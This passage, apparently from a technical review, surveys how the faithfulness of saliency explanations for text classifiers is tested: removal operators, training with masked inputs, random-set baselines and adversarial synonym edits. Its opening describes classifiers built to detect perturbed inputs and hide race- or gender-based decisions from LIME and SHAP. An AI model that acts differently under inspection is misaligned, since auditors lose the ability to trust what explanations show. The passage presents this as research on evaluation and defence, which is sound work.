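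In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a model can behave very differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones. They built classifiers that decided by race or gender on real data but switched to a harmless rule when they detected a perturbed input, so LIME and SHAP produced explanations that made the classifiers look harmless.

### Which replacement is least unfamiliar

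Hase and colleagues compared five replacement operators by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of a text's tokens at random and measuring the classifier's accuracy. They removed the same tokens with each operator, so they took a larger drop in accuracy to mean that the operator had produced a more unfamiliar input. They trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on SNLI and on film-review snippets.

| Operator | What happens to a removed token |
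|---|---|
| Attention mask | The model can no longer attend to its position |
| Mask symbol | The mask symbol takes its place |
| Deletion | It disappears and the text becomes shorter |
| Zero vector | Its embedding becomes all zeros |
| Marginalising | A language model suggests replacements, and the classifier's predictions are averaged over them |

The attention mask and the mask symbol did best. For BERT on the film snippets, zero vectors did up to 10.45 percentage points worse than the mask symbol. For RoBERTa on the same data, deletion did up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask.

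Marginalising was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator, which is surprising because it fills the gaps with plausible words. The lower accuracy may come from new, misleading evidence rather than unfamiliar text. If the language model fills "the acting is ___" with "terrible" in a positive review, the text is ordinary but contains evidence for the wrong label. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how familiar an input is.

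The ranking of operators also depends on the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that masking made nearly all sentences unfamiliar to an off-the-shelf Gemma, while deletion made only about a fifth unfamiliar. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in mask symbols during pretraining, whereas Gemma learned to predict the next word.

### Training on texts with gaps

Hase and colleagues recommend training the model on texts with gaps so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. In their method, called counterfactual training, they add a copy of each text in a training batch, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with gaps by as much as 22.9 points. It also removed most of the differences between the operators they retrained with.

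The explanation scores also changed a great deal. The table compares LIME with two search methods on two datasets. Random search runs the model on random sets of tokens and keeps the set with the best score. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, starts from ten random sets and improves each one step by step. Every method had the same limit, typically 1,000 passes through the model. Scores are in percentage points.

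| Dataset and method | Sufficiency, standard model | Sufficiency, trained with gaps | Comprehensiveness, standard model | Comprehensiveness, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| SNLI, random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| SNLI, local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2.15 | −1.56 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| BoolQ, random search | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
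| BoolQ, local search | −1.17 | −3.52 | 72.78 | 47.80 |

On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness score under random search fell by 24.16 points, the largest fall on any dataset. Hase and colleagues think unfamiliar inputs make high scores easy to get, because it is easier to find a set of tokens that pushes the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. If they are right, much of the 55.78 points had little to do with lost evidence.

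Random search also had a better sufficiency score than LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, though LIME had a better comprehensiveness score in 7 of 10. This is awkward for anyone who uses the scores to choose a method, because random search has no theory of which words matter and tries sets of words until one scores well. However, random search directly optimises the score used to evaluate it, while LIME does not.

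Random search may beat LIME because LIME gives poor explanations, or because a good sufficiency score is easy to get without a good explanation. Probably both are true to some extent. A set of tokens can be enough to produce a confident answer even if the model relied on other tokens when it read the full text, and a search through hundreds of sets is likely to find one. The lone "did" in the Tesla question may be such a case. Training with gaps made such sets harder to find on SNLI, where random search's sufficiency score went from −1.54 to 15.38, but random search still beat LIME there.

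Hase and colleagues conclude that once a model has trained on inputs with missing tokens, researchers can comfortably optimise both scores, and they recommend parallel local search for this. That seems too generous, because such training makes the model's response to a fragment more meaningful but doesn't show that the model actually used the tokens that would have been enough for its prediction.

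### Making every amount of masking familiar

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) describes a similar procedure for RoBERTa. It leaves half of each training batch intact. In each text in the other half, it replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all, with the mask symbol. Across 16 datasets, this caused no overall loss of accuracy on intact text, though training took up to about twice as long.

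Two checks, more careful than those in earlier research, tested whether training with masks had made masked text familiar to the model. The first used inputs in which every token was a mask. On these, a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common class. Ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse, while models trained with masks matched that baseline. The second was a statistical test that compared the model's internal activations on texts masked by each saliency method with its activations on randomly masked texts. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently. This kind of test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that an input is familiar.

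They then masked tokens in order of importance, recomputing the scores at each step as in recursive ROAR but without any retraining. These are the RACU scores for RoBERTa-base on short film-review snippets:

| Method | Tokens sorted by absolute value | Tokens sorted with signs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 23.5 | −12.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3 | 105.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 54.9 | 171.3 |

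Scores can exceed 100 because removing only the words that support an answer can push the model to the opposite answer, which lowers accuracy more than masking everything does. A search that directly optimised the test scored highest, at 187.3.

Madsen and colleagues expected leave-one-out to do well because it masks tokens, and their model has been trained to handle masks properly. But the test also masks tokens, which may favour leave-one-out too. They could not compare these results with an ordinary RoBERTa, because the test would be invalid without the special training.

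### Whether the trained model is still the one to explain

A second classifier that handles missing words better does little to explain an existing one, because the two may rely on different words even if they are equally accurate. Carton and colleagues found that the same rationale can score differently on two equally accurate versions of one model.

Training with gaps can also change which words the model relies on. If "superb" is missing from a review and the label is still "positive", training pushes the model to use whatever weaker evidence remains. It may then rely less on "superb" even in complete reviews. The 24-point fall on BoolQ could therefore mean that the standard model's score was inflated, or that the new model really depends less on any one set of words. Hase and colleagues' experiments can't separate these explanations. A planted cue might help, because researchers could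 check whether the score falls as much when both models are known to rely mainly on that cue.

Training can also make fragments familiar to a model in more than one way. Feng and colleagues trained their models to be unsure about shortened texts, while Hase and colleagues trained theirs to give the original label. The two methods could produce different confidence on the same fragment, and so different scores for the same explanation.

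The best reply to this objection is to use the specially trained model for the actual task. Madsen and colleagues insist that people should deploy the same model they test. Researchers can then test the explanation of a single prediction, which ROAR doesn't allow. This largely answers the objection for a developer who controls the training, since the special training reduces accuracy only slightly. It doesn't help an outside auditor who has to explain a model someone else has already trained.

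*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an August 2026 paper from the company Guide Labs on which Madsen also worked, builds this approach into its definition of faithfulness, because the model's training must have included the family of edits used in the test. The explanation must also predict the effects of those edits to within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \leq \xi$$

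where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the actual change that an edit causes in the model's raw output for answer $y$, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change predicted from the explanation alone.

Whether an explanation counts as faithful under this definition depends on which edits are tested. Leave-one-out agrees perfectly with the effects of masking single tokens, because those effects are its scores. If the edits also include masking two tokens, it fails on a review in which either "superb" or "moving" is enough to support the model's output. Both words score zero, so leave-one-out predicts that masking both will change nothing, but the output changes sharply.

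Guide Labs moved the masking from fine-tuning to the main training of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The model learns by restoring masked tokens, and the masked share varies at random from block to block. Its average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. So this kind of training is possible well beyond the scale of BERT.

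There is less evidence for Steerling-8B's token scores. The model computes them with integrated gradients, using the mask symbol as the baseline, and the paper describes the path from the mask to the actual word as one the model was trained on. But during training, each position held either a word or a mask, never a blend, so the model was trained only on the endpoints of the path. The paper's four interpretability metrics concern the model's internal concepts, and none measures whether the token scores predict the effect of masking a token.

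### Removing text from a chatbot's prompt

Most large language models learn to predict the next token and have no mask symbol. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding one in further training, but leave that to future work. They also mention telling a chatbot in the prompt that some of the content may be redacted, as Madsen did in another study. Other researchers use a token already in the model's vocabulary. Walker and Ewetz, for example, replace the sentences they remove with end-of-sequence tokens. Since that token normally marks the end of a text, a model may treat whatever follows as unrelated, which would lower the probability of the original answer even if the removed sentence was unimportant.

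*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, calls tests of this kind unreliable for large language models. One reason is that a model may answer from what it learned in training rather than from the prompt. Another is that edited inputs can contain patterns that affect the model in unintended ways. For instance, language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, so a passage rewritten by the model might change its answer because the model wrote it.

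How unfamiliar a shortened prompt is depends on what it contains. Rezaee and colleagues removed facts from a list, and a list of seven facts looks as ordinary as a list of eight. Here, the model's memory is probably a bigger problem than the gap left by the missing fact, and training the model on prompts with gaps would not reduce that problem.

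## Whether the way of editing decides which explanation method wins

Anyone running a removal test has to choose how to remove or replace words, even if the model was trained on texts with gaps. Deleting a word, replacing it with padding, and swapping in a plausible substitute can change the model's output by very different amounts, so the choice may decide which saliency method scores best.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) goes further and argues that a removal score is itself a saliency method. If so, a removal test measures how closely two saliency methods agree rather than faithfulness.

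### Why leave-one-out wins when the test deletes one word

The argument is easiest to check for a rationale with a single token $t$. Its comprehensiveness score is

$$m(x)_j - m(x \setminus \{t\})_j$$

which is exactly the leave-one-out score of $t$. Leave-one-out ranks first the token for which this difference is largest, so no other method can beat it. In the running example, deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.37. If no other single deletion lowers it by more, leave-one-out names "superb", and another method can at best tie.

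This guarantee no longer holds when the test deletes several words, because leave-one-out never deletes words together. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) deleted the words of short film-review snippets one after another, in order of importance, and averaged the falls in RoBERTa's confidence. Leave-one-out scored 0.509, well above random rankings at 0.218 but below LIME at 0.682. LIME's resemblance to a deletion test may help it here, but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

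### Three ways of editing, three winners

Ju and colleagues tested their argument on BERT with short film-review snippets. They compared leave-one-out with two other methods:

- *Marg* scores a word by averaging the classifier's output over the words that BERT considers likely in its place.
- *HEDGE* scores a stretch of text by replacing everything else with padding symbols and measuring how firmly the classifier still holds its prediction.

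They then edited 20% of the words in each snippet in three ways. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Important words deleted | Important words resampled by BERT | Unimportant words padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method does best on the test that edits text in the way most similar to its own. Summarising the results by the area under the curve instead gave the same three winners.

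The running example suggests why. In "the plot is thin but the acting is ___", BERT might well fill the blank with "good" or "excellent", because "but" signals a contrast with "thin". Resampling "superb" would then barely change the prediction, so Marg would give the word a low score. Leave-one-out would give it a high score, because deleting it leaves no praise. Each method's score for "superb" therefore matches the test that edits words the same way, which is resampling for Marg and deletion for leave-one-out. HEDGE looks for words that can sustain the prediction when everything else is padding, which is nearly what the padding test measures.

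The padding column is weaker evidence about operators than it looks, because Ju and colleagues changed both the operator and the words it was applied to. They padded the *unimportant* words and kept the important ones, so that test is closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness. Marg's lead under resampling is also only 0.013, and they give no margin of error. Still, the winners are the ones we would expect from their argument. They conclude that researchers should stop using such tests to compare saliency methods quantitatively.

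### The same problem in a model with nothing hidden

One might hope that the tests disagree only because neural networks are complicated. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that the disagreement also arises for a linear model, whose workings anyone can read off. Take a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, with these invented numbers:

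| Feature | Weight | Value | Change in output if set to zero | Average change if noise between 0 and 1 is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Setting features to zero makes B look more important, while adding noise makes A look more important, and each ranking is correct for its own kind of edit. In general, the effect of zeroing a feature is its weight times its value, so gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out are optimal for that edit. The effect of adding noise depends only on the weight, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal there.

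*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats many saliency methods as simple models that approximate the network on a particular set of edited inputs, and proves more generally that no method can be best on every such set. The exception is when the network is as simple as the approximation, because one explanation can then recover it exactly. The linear model above meets that condition, but its weights still lose to another ranking when the test replaces features with zero. So a removal test can mark down an explanation that describes the model completely.

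It is often hard to choose a removal operator for a test that no competing method already uses. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) counts 26 methods that work by removing features, each defined partly by how it removes them.

The usual advice is to test every method with the same edits, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* recommends this. It prevents one kind of unfairness, but a test can still favor the method that matches its way of editing. Ju and colleagues used the same edits for all three methods within each test, and the matching method still won.

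### Stating which question the score answers

The circularity charge seems partly overstated. The change in the model's output when someone deletes "superb" is a fact about the model, and leave-one-out measures it directly. If a developer wants to know that, agreement with leave-one-out counts in a method's favor. A removal test misleads people when they treat its result as the answer to a broader question.

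*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) develops this reply for models that write text. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help it predict "noir", but the prompt word "black" accounts for the meaning. A saliency method could correctly rank either first, depending on whether it is allowed to score the model's own earlier words.

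Nguyen therefore asks researchers to specify the quantity they are explaining, what they hold fixed, which output they mean, how the model generates it, and which features can receive a score. A test should then edit only those features and measure that same quantity. These choices matter in practice. On 120 factual questions, integrated gradients gave 29% of the total score to words the model had already generated and 25% to the question itself. Holding the generated words fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two rankings.

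But the five items don't include the replacement operator. Two removal tests could satisfy the same contract and still rank different methods first, as in the experiment by Ju and colleagues. The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is more precise here because it specifies the family of edits.

Even a complete specification leaves two difficulties. First, a researcher can choose the question after seeing which one favours a new method. Second, almost everyone who reads an explanation wants to know why the model called the review positive, rather than what would happen if BERT's padding symbol replaced four words. The choice of operator is supposed to be a technical detail in finding that out.

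Zhou and Shah challenge the reply in a different way. If a removal score defines a good explanation, we can search directly for the explanation with the best score. They did this with a beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. Its comprehensiveness score was 0.740, against LIME's 0.682, and it took slightly less time.

They then compared the methods on planted cues, where a removal score has no say in what counts as correct. These are the shares of cue words that each method ranked at the top:

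| Method | Sentence added to one class | Sentence added to both classes | Common words replaced in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gradient size | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The search did best when only one class had a planted sentence. Deleting that sentence turns the text into an ordinary example of the other class, so this cue suits the removal test. In the other cases, the search's better removal score gave it no clear advantage. Gradient size had a comprehensiveness score of only 0.327, yet it found more of the planted sentence than the search did when both classes had one. Small differences in removal scores are therefore a poor reason to prefer one decent method over another.

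Zhou and Shah also point out that for any saliency method, one can invent a test that it wins, by measuring the distance from that method's own scores. A guaranteed winner is therefore not enough to discredit a test, but there has to be an independent reason to care about what the test measures.

### Comparing the rationale with random sets of the same size

A more modest use of removal tests is to check whether an explanation does better than chance. Suppose deleting the two words a method selected lowers the model's confidence by 0.30. Deleting any two words from a short review may lower it nearly as much, so the test should compare this drop with the drops from deleting many random pairs of words from the same review.

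Say ten random pairs give falls of 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27, 0.28, 0.28, 0.29, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.34. Their average is 0.28, so almost all of the 0.30 is damage that any deletion would have caused. The named pair beats seven of the ten, a win rate of 70%. To test for significance, count the random sets that do at least as well as the rationale, which here is three, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets at least as good}}{1 + \text{number of random sets}} = \frac{1+3}{1+10} \approx 0.36$$

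A result this good would often occur by chance. The same fall of 0.30 would be impressive if the random pairs had averaged 0.05 and none had exceeded 0.12. Even then, $p$ could not go below 1/11, or about 0.09, without more random sets.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) builds an evaluation around this comparison. DeYoung and colleagues also included random rankings but averaged their results over each dataset, whereas ICE draws 50 random sets of tokens for every input to a large language model. It keeps the explanation's top 20% of tokens, edits the rest, and measures how much of the original prediction survives. This measure, NSR, is Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency without the clipping. The win rate is the share of random sets with a lower NSR than the explanation's. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55%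 to 60%, and anti-faithful below 50%.

On that scale, the invented rationale with a 70% win rate would count as faithful, even though it beats the average random pair by only 0.02. The scale is therefore lenient for a single input, so a win rate is best read alongside the size of the advantage.

ICE uses two operators. One deletes the unnamed tokens, and the other replaces them with tokens from other examples, after filtering out words that give away a label. In the paper's illustration, the rationale for "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" is "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", with an NSR of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Replacement gives "gorgeous a seductive an", with 0.39 and 68%. (The second text is hardly more natural than the first.)

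### How often the operator changed the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 500 examples from each of four English tasks: short film-review snippets, long film reviews, e-SNLI and news topics. For attention, changing the editing operator moved the win rate across the 55% line in 5 of 28 comparisons. The table shows those five and one case in which the operators agreed.

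| Model and task | Win rate, deletion (%) | Win rate, replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek, short snippets | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| GPT-2, short snippets | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0 | 51.1 |
| Qwen, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |

Most differences were small, with a median gap of about 3 percentage points over all 28 comparisons. Three of the five changed verdicts came from gaps of less than 9 points. But the large gaps can reverse a ranking, and a developer who tested with only one way of editing would miss this. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention beat gradient scores by 86.4% to 83.7% under deletion but lost by 42.6% to 83.4% under replacement.

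The direction also depends on text length. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short snippets, but on long reviews replacement did for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review degrades it too severely.

The pattern also holds in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. With the same 55% threshold for their attention results, the verdict changes in 9 of 39 comparisons, 4 of them in Chinese. Win rates under deletion ranged from 15.8% for GPT-2 on French to 82.7% for Qwen on German.

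Comparison with random sets also revealed weak explanations that a raw score would have hidden. In English, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50% under deletion, and 14 of those used gradient scores. Half of the 18 were between 45% and 50%, so "no better than chance" describes them better than the paper's label, "anti-faithful". Some individual cases were clearer failures. For several glowing film snippets, the gradient gave its top score to "a" and ignored the adjectives, and the rationale lost to every random set.

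The exact numbers warrant care. GPT-2's attention has a win rate of 15.8% on French in the main results but 49.0% in a separate check, though both kept 20% of the tokens. The wording of the prompt can also matter as much as the operator. On short snippets, GPT-2's attention beat its gradient scores by 10.7 points with one prompt and lost by 11.8 with another.

The significance tests are also less sensitive than they appear. On BERT, Basu and Chakraborty used 100 random sets for each of 500 short snippets. After correction for multiple tests, LIME's explanations were significantly better than random on 11.4% of snippets, while three other methods' explanations were not significantly better on any. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101. If the correction covers all 500 snippets, at least 50 of them must reach that minimum before any counts as significant. A method with no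 significant results could therefore still have beaten every random set on as many as 49 snippets.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that the arrangement of removed pixels matters in tests without retraining too, so matching the size of the random sets may not be enough either. In text, scattered random words may be a poor match for a method that selects a whole phrase.

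More importantly, comparing against random sets doesn't remove the advantage of an explanation method that matches the way of editing. It corrects for the damage that any deletion causes, but leave-one-out would still be better placed than Marg to beat random sets under deletion. The comparison can show that an explanation is better than chance, but not that one method is more faithful than another.

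### What agreement between operators is worth

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two operators and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible, since a method that wins only because it matches the test should stop winning when the test changes. A lead that survives the change must have another cause. In the results of Ju and colleagues, leave-one-out and Marg both beat HEDGE whether the test deleted the important words or resampled them.

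Rankings can also agree across ways of editing because the tests share a fault. Picard and colleagues compared over 15 saliency methods on an image classifier, using 11 ways of filling in removed pixels. When they removed the important pixels first, the methods' ranking depended heavily on the filling. The ranking changed much less when they started from a blank image and inserted the important pixels first. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, so they think the score mostly reflected how quickly each method got the classifier past such images.

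As a check, Basu and Chakraborty report that the operators agreed on explanations known to be good or bad. The bad ones are cases where the gradient chose "a". People find that choice absurd, but a model might use the word. The good ones seem to count as good mainly because they have high win rates. Models with planted cues would make a better check, since the right answer would not depend on either operator.

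Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three methods on a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the ranking depended on how they edited the pixels. When they replaced the removed pixels with noise, the plain gradient came first with a score of 20.23 (lower is better) and layer-wise relevance propagation came last with 25.19. When they blurred the pixels instead, layer-wise relevance propagation came first with 19.31. Both settings are common in published work, so a researcher could pick whichever favours a new method without appearing to do anything improper.

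By contrast, Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA, their own method for language models, ranked first and the same competitor second on five removal and insertion scores, and that retraining the model did not change this ranking. This is limited evidence about operators, because they give no figures for the retraining and the five scores differ mainly in the order of the edits and how they summarise the curve. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents a method for an image model, tests the operator more directly. Its method beat integrated gradients whether the edit replaced pixels with an average colour or blurred them.

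The *MambaLIFT* comparison also chose the average colour as its main test in advance and fixed the method's settings before using the 1,000 test images. This makes it harder to pick a flattering operator afterwards. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking methods across many settings instead of one, which should also help, but someone still has to choose the settings. For example, a list with four kinds of masking and one of resampling would favour methods that mask.

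## Whether a changed explanation shows a bad method or a changed model

A consistency test removes nothing, so it avoids the choice between deleting, padding and resampling, but it assumes that the edit doesn't change the model's reason for its prediction. Suppose "plot" becomes "story" in the running example, the classifier still outputs "positive", and the top score moves from "superb" to "story". Either the saliency method is unreliable, or the classifier relied on different words after the edit.

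### Attacks that keep the label and change the explanation

Much of the evidence against saliency methods comes from deliberate attacks. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for tiny changes to a photograph that would alter the saliency map as much as possible without changing the label. On a photograph of a trailer truck, their attack moved the high scores from the truck to a cloud above it for all three methods they tested. Even random noise disturbed the maps. Across 512 photographs, the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after the noise overlapped by less than 30% on average.

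Their conclusion is milder than the title of the paper. They point out that the gradient correctly describes the model's response to small changes both before and after the attack. To a first approximation, the change in the gradient is

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $S$ is the model's output for the predicted class, $\delta$ is the edit and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $S$. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so no edit can change the gradient. If the plain gradient does change, the model must respond differently at the new input. The method has done its job, but someone who wants to know why the network answered "trailer truck" learns little from a correct gradient that points to a cloud.

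In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), Sinha, Chen and colleagues attacked explanations of text classifiers. Their program starts with the most important words, as measured by leave-one-out, and tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each. A replacement must be the same part of speech, keep the sentence's meaning close to the original and leave the predicted label unchanged. Of the replacements that pass, the program keeps the one that changes the explanation most.

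The table shows the rank correlation between integrated gradients scores before and after the edit, on short film-review snippets. For comparison, Sinha and colleagues also picked edits at random from those that passed.

| Model | Attack, up to 10% of words | Random pick, up to 10% | Attack, 40–50% of words | Random pick, 40–50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
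| BERT, trained to resist attacks | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

They conclude that integrated gradients and LIME are both fragile. But randomly picked edits also produce more than half of the drop from a perfect correlation, so the explanations change a good deal even when no attacker chooses the edits.

The edits are also more disruptive than the constraints suggest. GPT-2's average perplexity rose from 131 on the original snippets to between 238 and 287 on the attacked ones, which therefore read much less naturally. In one case, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick", and DistilBERT's confidence in "negative" fell from 0.98 to 0.57, so the model's reasoning probably changed too. The attackers have a stronger case with RoBERTa, whose average confidence stayed at 0.98 after four replacements while its explanations still changed.

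### Limiting how far the output can move

The stability measure of Yin and colleagues adds a limit on the model's confidence. It searches for the edit $\tilde{x}$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathcal{D}\big(m(x), m(\tilde{x})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |s_y(x) - s_y(\tilde{x})| \leq \tau, \quad \|x-\tilde{x}\|_0 \leq k$$

where $m(x)$ is the ranking of the tokens, $\mathcal{D}$ is the difference between two rankings and $s_y$ is the probability of the predicted class. The last condition allows at most $k$ replaced words. Yin and colleagues set $k$ to 4 and $\tau$ to 0.1 for BERT. The stability score is the rank correlation for the worst edit that the search finds, so higher is better.

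These are some of the results for BERT on Yelp reviews and news articles:

| Method | Yelp: stability | Yelp: comprehensiveness score | News: stability | News: comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPGD | 0.832 | 0.285 | 0.869 | 0.256 |
| Gradient size | 0.798 | 0.273 | 0.843 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.793 | 0.417 | 0.761 | 0.284 |
| LIME | 0.002 | 0.511 | 0.115 | 0.461 |
| Random | −0.254 | 0.166 | −0.392 | 0.039 |

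LIME has the best comprehensiveness score on both datasets and by far the worst stability of the four real methods. Its randomness may partly explain the poor stability. Two sets of random scores should have a correlation of about zero, but here the correlation is well below zero because the search keeps the worst result it finds. The search will also lower the measured stability of any method whose scores vary by chance. Yin and colleagues gave LIME at most 800 randomly altered copies of Yelp reviews that average 120 words, so its scores might have changed noticeably if they had run it twice on the same review.

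Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure this variation directly in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, though on tabular data rather than text. They run each method 50 times on the same input and count how many of the top features have a reliable order. With a random forest as the model, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74% to 100% of inputs, depending on the dataset. A consistency test of LIME needs a similar check, because the explanation might have changed even without the edit.

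An edit that barely changes the model's output isn't necessarily harmless. In one news article, the search turned "general motors" into "comprehensive motors" and "billion" into "trillion". The classifier's confidence did not change, but the correlation between the word-importance rankings before and after the edit was only 0.317 for DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input. The classifier separated business from world news, so it may well have used the company's name, which the edit removed. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a low stability score could come from the model or from the method.

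### The same label for a different reason

Ju and colleagues argue that tests with perturbed examples cannot discredit a saliency method, because a model can give the perturbed example the same label for a different reason. With two classes, even a model that chose labels at random would repeat its label half the time.

A model's confidence can also stay the same when the basis for its prediction changes. The earlier classifier outputs 0.9 if a review contains "superb" or "moving". Changing "a moving story with superb acting" to "a moving story with sublime acting" leaves the output at 0.9, but because the classifier never learned "sublime", the output now depends entirely on "moving". A faithful explanation has to change as well, so it would score worse on a consistency test.

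To find out whether this happens in trained networks, Ju and colleagues trained a model whose classifier receives only the words that an extractor selects, so they could see the reason for a prediction without a saliency method. The extractor selected 20% of the words in film snippets and 40% in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. They then searched for synonym substitutions that kept the label but changed the selected words as much as possible, counting a word and its synonym as the same word.

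| Film snippets | 10% of words edited | 20% of words edited |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the two selections (F1) | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Cases with no selected word in common | 31.8% | 50.5% |

The overlap on MNLI was higher, between 0.37 and 0.52. For about a third of the film snippets, the classifier gave the same label after a light edit but based it on entirely different words. This is good evidence that the basis for a prediction can change even when the label stays the same.

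This evidence is weaker for ordinary classifiers. The snippets average about 19 words, so the extractor could select only about four, and a small change can replace all of them. A classifier that reads the whole text might shift its reliance more gradually. Ju and colleagues also searched for the worst edit, as the attackers had done.

The selected words may also not be the model's reason for its prediction. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* described a selector that signals the label through the position of a word, and *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* gives a version that is harder to notice, in which the selector works out the label from the whole text and then picks the three most positive or most negative words to match. The selection would look sensible but would only pass on a decision already made. If the extractor in the experiment by Ju and colleagues worked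 like this, two selections with no word in common could express the same judgement, reached in the same way. Similar selections would then not be necessary for similar reasoning, although Ju and colleagues treat them as necessary but not sufficient.

### What ordinary edits do

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* also tests two select-then-predict models on edits not chosen for their effect. The researchers replaced a noun, verb or adjective in a film snippet with the highest-ranked of BERT's 30 suggestions that a synonym dictionary also listed. People judged that 91 of 100 edits kept the sentiment, and that the same rationale was still adequate in all 91.

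Among edits that kept the prediction, the rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. Usually only one word entered or left the rationale. Two or more words changed in 8.0% of cases for the first model and 1.2% for the second. These changes are much smaller than those Ju and colleagues found by searching for the worst edit. If other models behave similarly, the assumption behind consistency tests is reasonable for most ordinary edits but poor for edits chosen by an attack. A low score on handwritten pairs would then be stronger evidence against a method than a low score under attack.

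The changes that did occur were hard to predict. In the first model, over 70% of them involved words other than the edited one, often five or more words away. Graduate students who knew machine learning looked at ten of the model's real selections, then tried to match selections to the original and edited versions of new sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing. The study is small, but it gives little reason to trust human intuition about which edits affect a model.

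### Keeping the model's reasoning steady, or measuring how much it changed

Ju and colleagues suggest two ways to make consistency tests fairer. One is to test saliency methods on models that resist attacks, such as those trained on attacked texts with their correct labels (adversarial training). The other is to leave out low-confidence predictions, where they expect the model's reasoning to be more random.

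The results of Sinha and colleagues are discouraging for both suggestions. Their adversarially trained BERT had the least stable explanations of the three models. On news articles, the correlation between its explanations before and after a light attack was 0.38, compared with 0.81 for DistilBERT and 0.73 for RoBERTa. They did not report an ordinary BERT for comparison, so adversarial training may not have caused the instability, but there is no sign that it helped. Such training rewards a model for keeping its label under attack, which the model can do by switching to other evidence. The second suggestion, filtering by confidence, would probably exclude few of RoBERTa's predictions, because their average confidence was 0.98.

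Another approach, used in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), is to divide the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the model's internal representation of the input. Suppose two edits to an input each change the explanation by 40%, but the first changes the representation by 2% and the second changes it by 40%. The ratios are 20 and 1, and only the first case looks like a fault in the method.

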